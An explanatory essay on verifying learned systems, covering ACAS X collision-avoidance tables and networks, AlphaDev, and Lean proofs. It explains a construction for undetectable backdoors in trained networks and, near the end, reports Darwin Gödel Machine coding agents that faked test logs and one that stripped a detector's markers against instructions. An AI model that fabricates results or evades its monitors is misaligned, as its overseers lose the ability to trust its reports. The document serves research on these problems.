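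Researchers often prove a substitute for the property they care about. One VNN-COMP problem set concerns a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. The researchers wrote variations of each question, used a language model to turn each variation into a point described by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The verifier checked whether a small classifier gave the same label to every point in the box. This problem set and a similar one of medical questions produced 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

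A proof here doesn't cover a rephrasing that falls outside the box. A counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence would produce. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, although that model does most of the interpretation.

Another problem set uses a second trained network as part of the specification. An image generator should draw a car at a requested distance, and the second network estimates the distance in the finished picture. The verifier proves that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the second network misjudges distances, the picture can show the car at the wrong distance even though the proof is valid.

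### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues prove that a dishonest firm hired to train a company's network could insert a *backdoor* that the company would be unable to find. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only someone with a secret key can trigger.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a check to the network that reads fine details of each input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the network changes its answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The firm can trigger the backdoor by slightly altering almost any input. The company can't forge a signature, so no efficient test of outputs alone will find an input on which the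 two networks differ.

Someone who inspected the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide the backdoor from inspection in some simple kinds of network. These networks start with a layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The firm draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient procedure can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and training data.

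The theorem also limits what verifiers can do. A sound verifier can never certify the tampered network as robust, because small changes to its inputs can alter its answers. If an efficient, sound verifier could reliably certify the honest version, the company could use it to tell the two apart, which contradicts the theorem. So no such verifier can reliably certify honest networks of this kind, even if they are robust.

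The theorem assumes a dishonest trainer, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. Randomised smoothing still works as a defence, because its guarantee holds for any original network, including a tampered one. The company could also choose the random numbers itself and repeat the training to check the result. A buyer of hand-written software faces dishonest suppliers too, but can ask for a proof that the code meets its specification, like the one for seL4. No supplier of a large language model can yet offer a comparable proof.

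## Aircraft collision avoidance built by rules, by optimisation and by training

Engineers have written rules for keeping aircraft from colliding, replaced the rules with a computer-optimised table, and trained neural networks to imitate a similar table. These systems all do much the same job, and their main requirement is unusually easy to write down. They should prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

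### TCAS and its forgotten reasons

Regulators worldwide require large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a backup for when air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. TCAS estimates the time until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. For aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots, the estimate is 30 seconds. If the time is short and the aircraft are likely to be at similar altitudes, TCAS issues an *advisory*, an instruction to the pilot, such as to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. It can later strengthen or reverse the advisory.

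The estimate assumes that both aircraft carry on as they are, so the designers added many rules to cope with poor measurements and with aircraft that change course. With these rules, TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of collision. But Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, write that engineers crafted the logic by hand over many years and that it included "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". When engineers tried to correct one part, the change had unexpected effects on others. According to Rosenkrans in *ACAS X* (2014), Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a safety forum that only a small number of people really understood the logic.

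In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues) attributes the accident to conflicting orders from TCAS and air traffic control. If one pilot follows TCAS and the other follows a controller, both may climb or both may descend, and TCAS then needs to reverse its original advisory because it no longer separates them. The accident drew attention to the rules for reversing advisories, and in November 2005 the US standards body RTCA published a safety analysis of a proposed change to those rules.

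Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes, but *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that it took nearly six years to develop and validate.

If nobody remembers why a TCAS rule exists, engineers have no stated claim to test, unlike with TimSort. An engineer who wants to change the rule has to run simulations to find out what it does, much as with a trained network.

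### A table of best decisions

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a replacement, ACAS X. Its engineers write a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and set penalties for unwanted events, instead of writing rules for when to climb or descend. A computer then uses the model and penalties to work out the best advisory for each situation.

The model is a *Markov decision process*. Each of its states combines quantities such as the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest and the current advisory. For every state and advisory, the model gives the probabilities of the states that might come next, which allow for slow pilots and unexpected manoeuvres. Let C(s, a) be the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that state s′ follows. The lowest expected cost from s onwards, J(s), is then

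J(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

where the sum covers all possible next states. The computer starts with the moment when the aircraft pass each other, because the cost of each outcome is known there, and works backwards one step at a time. This method is *dynamic programming*.

In one of Castle's examples, a near collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an alert now would leave a 1 per cent chance of a near collision. Its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The system could instead wait a few seconds to see whether the aircraft are on dangerous courses. If they are not, it gives no alert and the cost is zero. If they are, a late alert leaves a 10 per cent chance of a near collision and has an expected cost of 0.11, which is still lower than the 0.5 from giving no alert and running a 50 per cent chance. If the probability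 of dangerous courses is q, waiting has an expected cost of 0.11q, so it is better than alerting now when q is below about 18 per cent. If the engineers double the cost of an alert, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and the system gives fewer early alerts.

The table's advisories have the lowest possible expected cost under the given model and costs, apart from errors from dividing continuous quantities into steps. Training a network by gradient descent does not guarantee this. As with reward shaping, the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen target, so a wrong model or wrong costs can still produce a bad table. The method also works only for problems with few quantities, because each added quantity multiplies the size of the table.

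In flight, ACAS X estimates the state once a second, looks up the cost of each advisory and issues the one with the lowest cost. In another of Castle's examples, giving no alert has a cost of 0.8 and levelling off has a cost of 0.1, so the system advises levelling off.

An engineer can't learn much by reading millions of numbers in a table. The model and the costs explain those numbers, and are short enough for people to read and dispute. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected the safety community to find such models straightforward to check, because engineers can build them from records of real flights.

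### Nine rounds of changing the costs

The first table had serious faults. Holland and colleagues describe how the team corrected them in nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round the team simulated ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters, looked for behaviour that pilots or controllers would dislike, changed the costs and recalculated the table. The team measured safety on millions of encounters generated from a model of nine months of US radar data, and nuisance alerts on more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy airports. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually.

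By the main measure of safety, all nine tables were much better than TCAS. But the first table reversed its advisories nearly five times as often. In one simulated encounter it reversed its instructions to the pilot ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Dynamic programming had correctly optimised the engineers' objective, but that objective penalised reversals too lightly.

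The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. The state therefore has to record whether a reversal has already happened, just as the painting robot's state had to include the colour of the first room. The first three tables also gave more advisories to climb or descend than TCAS did, even though they gave fewer alerts overall, so the team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The optimiser then replaced many of these advisories with milder ones, such as levelling off.

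The main measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. This was 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for the ninth version of ACAS X. Part of the ratio comes from near collisions that the system causes by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely, and this part fell from 1.62 per cent with TCAS to 0.81 per cent with ACAS X. Reversals fell by about two-thirds, and advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude fell by about half. Holland and colleagues also report fewer alerts, but they give the reduction as 59 per cent in the abstract and 50 per cent in the body of the paper.

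The figures on alerts and reversals may be slightly too favourable, because the team measured them on the same recorded encounters it had used for tuning. All nine versions did well on safety, so that result isn't due to picking one that happened to score well. However, it still depends on how closely the simulated encounters and pilots resemble real ones.

ACAS X went through nine versions in fifteen months, while a small update to TCAS took nearly six years. The six years included validation for service, and the fifteen months produced only a prototype for a flight test, but the behaviour of ACAS X was evidently still easier to change. An engineer who disliked reversals could raise one penalty and let the computer work out the consequences for every state. The consequences were not always welcome. For example, the final version strengthened its advisories 6 per cent more often than TCAS,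 because it tended to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it only if necessary.

### Checking 649 billion points

Simulations can miss rare failures, so the development of ACAS X also included formal verification. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared the system's table with advisories they could prove safe.

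No one can prove that ACAS X always prevents a near collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Researchers instead calculated a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The model assumes that the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, until it reaches that speed. If it starts in level flight and the pilot reacts at once, its height gain after t seconds is at least

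4t² feet for the first 3.1 seconds, and 25t − 39 feet after that.

The aircraft therefore gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the other aircraft is flying level at the original altitude, the advisory is safe as long as the two are still more than 500 feet apart horizontally at that moment. The model also allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction at up to a third of gravity before responding. After three seconds at that limit, the aircraft is descending at 32 feet a second, and it needs about 17 seconds from the start of the advisory to get 100 feet above its original altitude.

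Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to prove that advisories given inside their safe regions never lead to a near collision in the model. The theorem has the same form as a Hoare triple, with the precondition that the aircraft start inside a safe region and the postcondition that no near collision occurs.

After that, checking an entry in the table took only simple arithmetic. Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 combinations of the positions, speeds and previous advisories that the table uses as grid points. With a three-second delay, 2.3 per cent of them were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory was. With no delay, 2.4 per cent were counterexamples.

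The other 97.7 per cent of points include some where the researchers could not prove any advisory safe, so no other advisory would have been better by this standard. Many of the 15 billion counterexamples may be harmless, because the researchers assumed that the pilot would follow one advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. They also assumed the worst about what the pilot might do before responding.

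The comparison also assumed that ACAS X had perfect sensors and that the other aircraft flew in a straight line and didn't react, which made the task easier for ACAS X. It left out states between the grid points, where ACAS X blends neighbouring table entries, and the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight for things like nearby ground.

Some counterexamples revealed real faults. In one, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descended at the same rate. They would have passed safely, but the table advised the first pilot to stop climbing. Levelling off put the two aircraft on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would be closest horizontally, which the developers began improving. Jeannin and colleagues write that discussions of the counterexamples had already led to changes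 in the design.

The safe regions don't depend on how the table was produced, so after another round of tuning, engineers can run the same comparison on the new version without repeating the proof. They could also use the regions to check advisories from TCAS. The table that optimisation produced is simple enough to check against this specification, although the specification and its proof did not come from optimisation.

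### Networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little spare memory. Developers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft reach similar altitudes, which is divided into nine values.

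This is a favourable case for training, because the table provides the desired answer for as many examples as the developers want. But a network can still differ from the table in places. The developers tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out such differences.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a verifier for networks of this size, which were about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. It combined a standard method for solving linear inequalities with splitting on ReLUs, and it usually had to split on only a small share of each network's 300 ReLUs. They tested ten properties, some on many of the networks and others on just one. In the table below, "clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed, and the lowest-scoring advisory is the best.

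| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set level | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
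| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advisory is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network tested |
| If they are far apart vertically and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the 1 network tested |

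Katz and colleagues proved three more properties, each for a single network. Checking the first property in the table took more than four days of computing.

The 35 networks with counterexamples to the second property were behaving acceptably, and the fault was in the specification. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they could keep advising a turn after the other aircraft was far away. The counterexample to the last property was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their tool used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not fully guaranteed to be sound.

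### From single advisories to whole encounters

The ten properties do not include the most important one, that the aircraft avoid each other. Each property concerns a single advisory, but an encounter is a sequence of advisories.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent near collisions over whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and a second aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. A system that is safe in real conditions should also be safe under these assumptions.

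The researchers used reachability analysis, working backwards from every possible near collision, one second at a time, to the limit of the system's range at 10 nautical miles. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded each state to a grid before running the networks. When the analysis produced a path to a near collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the path was safe there, they made the grid finer and repeated the analysis.

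The proof failed because the method found near collisions, usually in under a minute, and replays on the original networks confirmed them. In one case, the aircraft carrying the system had begun to move away from the path of another aircraft approaching from behind when the networks issued an instruction to turn back into that path.

Random testing would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same ideal assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision. When they were converging vertically as well, the average was 0.07, so more than nine batches in ten would probably have contained none. By the rule of three, a batch with no near collisions puts the failure rate below 2 in a million. That bound would have been correct in this case, but it would not have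 shown where the remaining failures were.

Bak and Tran proved one version safe. This version rounds its inputs to a grid both in operation and in the analysis. The proof covers only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than airliners normally cruise. It required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. When they tried speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a case in which the original networks led to a near collision.

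These results concern an early prototype, and they don't show that training caused every failure, because Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the original table. In one case, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as a fast one came within range, but by then it was too late. A table with the same range limit might have failed too. In another case, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

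Checking one advisory at a time can guarantee the safety of a whole encounter if the property checked is an invariant, like the one in the proof of insertion sort. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses such a property. An advisory is *safeable* if following it for one more step leaves some later advisory that can still prevent a near collision. If an encounter starts in a safeable position and the system always chooses a safeable advisory, another will be available at the next step.

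Researchers tested nine networks trained to imitate VerticalCAS, a simplified system loosely based on an early ACAS X prototype. They divided the safety property into 42,032 queries for the network verifier Reluplex, which found counterexamples to 3,957 of them, or about 9 per cent. Reluplex could handle only regions with straight edges, so the researchers cautiously enlarged the unsafe regions, and some of the counterexamples may be harmless. Many of the counterexamples for advisories following "clear of conflict" occurred about seven seconds before the aircraft would get too close horizontally, so developers know where to improve the networks. VerticalCAS is not intended for use in aircraft, but the experiment shows that engineers can state the main safety requirement in a form that a network verifier can check.

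### What aviation authorities accept

Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* describes how ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, was approved. US and European standards bodies finished its technical standard in September 2018, and the FAA later accepted the system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, added ACAS Xa to its standards in November 2022, and Europe approved its use in March 2025.

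Bianco also writes that the versions on board aircraft compress the table with neural networks. This doesn't match the developers' descriptions. Holland and colleagues describe a numeric table for use on the aircraft, and Castle describes loading the table into the avionics. Katz, Bak and their colleagues studied networks for the ACAS Xu prototype, and Julian and colleagues studied networks for VerticalCAS. The approved airliner system therefore most likely uses the table, and its approval is not a precedent for certifying a trained network.

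The table was a new kind of thing to certify. In 2010 Kochenderfer and colleagues expected most of the certification process to stay the same, with extensive simulations and flight tests. But they warned that engineers might not be able to understand the logic by reading it, in which case the safety community would also need confidence in the method that generated it. That method, dynamic programming, applies a short equation to a model that people can inspect. It is less clear what would justify the same confidence in a training run.

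Conventional rules for aircraft software require developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. The FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, requires that AI be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. According to Airways, the roadmap distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

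The US is still working out what the demonstration should consist of. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on three years of research, names collision avoidance as a promising use of AI. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and calls for significant advances before AI is used in safety-critical systems.

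In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a more detailed proposal, with draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects from developers, who should define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test the system's robustness and monitor it in service. The agency says that using AI cannot lower the expected level of safety.

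The draft covers networks trained on examples, so its methods could apply to networks that imitate a collision-avoidance table. But Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the draft as preparation for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA puts systems that act with little or no human intervention in a higher category, which would probably include a drone that turned by itself on a network's advice.

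A joint US and European standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning is also unfinished. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

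## Search that must pass a checker, and hand-written limits around learned parts

Engineers could use the safe regions for ACAS X to test any table of advisories, however it was produced. Developers can also make passing such a test a condition of acceptance. A search proposes candidates, and a *checker* accepts a candidate only if its proof, or an exhaustive test, succeeds. If the checker never accepts a faulty candidate, whatever the search returns meets the specification, however it was found.

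A long search may return a candidate that passed ordinary tests by luck. A sound checker prevents this, however many candidates the search tries. But the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to come across a mistake in the checker or a gap in the specification.

### Learning from counterexamples

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* is a loop between two programs. The first proposes a candidate that gives the right answer on every test so far. The second, the checker, tries to prove the candidate correct on all inputs. If it finds an input where the candidate fails, it adds that input to the tests, and the first program proposes a new candidate.

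Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The specification is that the result must be at least as large as each of them and must equal one of them. The loop might go like this:

| Candidate | Checker's result |
|---|---|
| x | Fails when x = 0 and y = 1 |
| y | Fails when x = 1 and y = 0 |
| x + y | Fails when x = 1 and y = 1 |
| y if x < y, otherwise x | Proved for all inputs |

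The third candidate is wrong but passed both tests collected by then, so a developer who stopped there would have missed the error. The loop ends only when the checker proves a candidate correct, which here requires two cases, x < y and x ≥ y.

Each counterexample rules out the failed candidate and any others that fail on the same input. If the list of candidates is finite, the loop must therefore end by finding a correct program or showing that the list doesn't contain one. But this may take far too long. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) tried the loop and several other established methods on short routines that sort a fixed number of items. None found a routine for more than three items.

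### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, a system from Google DeepMind, got further by learning which instructions to try. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it treats programming as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. The reward depends on how well the program sorts a set of test inputs and on how short or fast it is. A neural network trained on earlier games guides the choice of moves.

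AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version the researchers knew of. Its routine for four matches the human version at 28, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. The researchers translated the routines into C++, and they are now part of a standard library that programs call trillions of times a day. Sorting five items became up to about 70 per cent faster, and sorting more than 250,000 items about 1.7 per cent faster. These gains were not guaranteed, and on one Intel processor, sorting 262,144 floating-point numbers became 1.2 per cent slower.

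The claim that the routines sort correctly is much stronger. A finite test covers every possible list of three numbers. Ullrich and Hack explain that such a routine contains no constants and can only copy numbers and compare them with one another. It therefore handles 30, 80, 50 exactly as it handles 1, 3, 2. Three numbers can be in 13 orders: six with no ties, six with exactly two numbers equal, and one with all three equal. If a routine sorts all 13, it sorts every list of three.

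An exhaustive test proves a program correct only if someone has also shown that the cases cover every possible input. Ullrich and Hack argue that it is enough to test every order of distinct numbers, but some of the programs they allow can pass that test and still fail on ties. For example, a routine for two numbers could copy whichever is strictly smaller into a spare register, put the larger in second place, and then copy the spare register into first place. This sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly. Given 5, 5, it copies neither number into the spare register, which keeps its starting value of 0, so the output is 0, 5. The routine for three numbers printed in their paper does handle ties.

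Six numbers can come in 4,683 different orders, counting ties, and seven in 47,293. Mankowitz and colleagues reduced the number of lists to test to 64 and 128 by proving that, for programs like AlphaDev's, a routine that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. Ullrich and Hack write that the usual form of this principle doesn't cover code in which comparing and moving are separate instructions, so the shortcut depends on the conditions in that proof. Anyone who doubts the shortcut can test all 47,293 orders, which takes little computation.

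Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a random search that made small changes to a program. It tried up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev tried at most 12 million. Both searches used the same test of correctness, so learning reduced the number of programs tried to find good routines but didn't change the reason to trust them.

The AlphaDev researchers also reported that they had checked about 10³² possible programs by brute force, with some shortcuts, and proved that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program that uses a lookup table. The claim is therefore false for programs in general, though it may still be true for the kinds of instruction that the researchers considered. Neri does not dispute that AlphaDev's routine sorts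 correctly.

A search can leave evidence that lets other people check its result. *Sorting networks* are fixed lists of steps, each of which compares two places and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) reports a search which found that a sorting network for 11 items needs at least 35 steps. The search produced 93 gibibytes of data, which the researchers turned into a certificate. A checking program with its own machine-checked proof of correctness verified the certificate in 34 minutes, so a sceptic doesn't need to trust the search program.

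AlphaDev did not always have a complete test of correctness. It also produced a routine for decoding numbers in Google's Protocol Buffer format, which ran about three times as fast as the human version. The researchers checked this routine on 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases, but it has to handle inputs of up to five bytes, and there are about a trillion five-byte sequences. The search had used the same 80 inputs, so passing them doesn't support even a statistical bound on the routine's error rate.

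Other searches prove some properties of a design and test others. Jin, Phothilimthana and Roy (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search using Property Guided Synthesis*, searched for better network designs by replacing one piece at a time. Their program proves that each new piece has certain properties, such as a minimum number of layers, without running the network, but it has to train the whole network to measure its accuracy. Starting from one image classifier, the search found a slightly more accurate design with 96 per cent fewer parameters.

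### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Mathematics suits this approach because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a program called the *kernel* checks every step, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

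AI systems now write very large proofs in Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges. The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, and Computational Complexity (2026) describes the solution as fully formulated in Lean.

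The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It had 17 million lines of Lean and no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

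The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions were whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not another, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the checker.

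The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to the first three questions and finds the proof valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote the statement, which experts had vetted. Because this specification was in Mathlib before Alpöge released the proof, neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the task easier.

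Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It proves the same five theorems with identical statements, so nobody had to compare it with the first version line by line. It passed all six checkers that Rubinstein ran, in five hours.

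People don't yet understand the proof in the ordinary sense. Rubinstein's working guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. This example supports the commenter on Flint's essay who said that a formal proof can justify trust without understanding. The proof can do so here because the statement it proves is short, precise and already agreed.

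### Misstated theorems and faulty checkers

Xena gives an example of a theorem stated incorrectly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This makes the statement false, so nobody can prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it.

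Some statements are also too long to check by eye. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and he thought the best evidence that they were correct was that the proof worked.

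The code may also prove something other than the result people have in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code stated these main theorems, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might assume it did.

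The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced in Lean with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda, a separately written checker, did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the false proof got past both checkers. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

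Lawrence Paulson, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. But an AI specialised in cybersecurity soon found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker clearly isn't infallible, but a false proof now has to exploit two different faults at once.

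The false disproof also shows why checkers need more care when AI does the searching. People writing proofs rarely stumble on a bug in the kernel. But if a powerful search gets credit for any accepted proof, exploiting a kernel bug, which is a form of specification gaming, is rewarded as much as finding a valid proof and may be easier.

Lean's developers have since proved some of the checkers correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. The official kernel checked this proof, so the argument is partly circular, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Both checkers accepted the proof of the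 Riemann hypothesis.

### Software that AI writes and proves correct

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof, with what de Moura calls heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner, an engineer who works on Lean. The program executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. If AI can do most of the work that made seL4's proof so expensive, one of the main reasons for leaving software unverified will disappear.

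Success rates for AI-written verified programs have varied widely by language. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Dafny's may be higher partly because it fills in many proof steps automatically. The models are now more than a year old, and judging by the 2026 proofs, current ones would probably do much better.

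A failure in this setting is usually harmless, because the checker rejects the program and the model can try again. By contrast, a coding agent that only has to pass tests, as in *SpecBench*, can fail without anyone noticing. The remaining work is writing the specifications, where AI could make mistakes that no proof checker would catch.

### Two machines that change themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine* in 2003 as a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It spends some of its time searching for proofs about its own code, and it makes a change only after proving that doing so now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one. The proof relies on axioms that describe the machine's hardware, environment and goal. If these axioms are right, no change can lower the machine's expected reward.

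The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to prove that a change is beneficial, which its designers argue is impossible in practice for most changes. Better theorem provers would help only up to a point, because nobody has formally defined what it means to be good at the coding problems people bring. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, all built on the same fixed language model. It picks an agent, has it edit its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked.

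The changes affected things like how an agent edits files and whether it compares several attempts. During the search, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to fix, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. A system that needed a proof before each change would probably have made none of these large gains.

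But some agents also claimed to have run tests when they had not, and wrote false logs showing that the tests had passed. The researchers then tried rewarding agents for not inventing the output of their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on, although it had been instructed not to. The researchers discovered this because they kept a record of every change. Schmidhuber's machine would have needed to prove that such a change was useful before making it, but it could have found that proof if its formal goal had been to maximise the detector's score.

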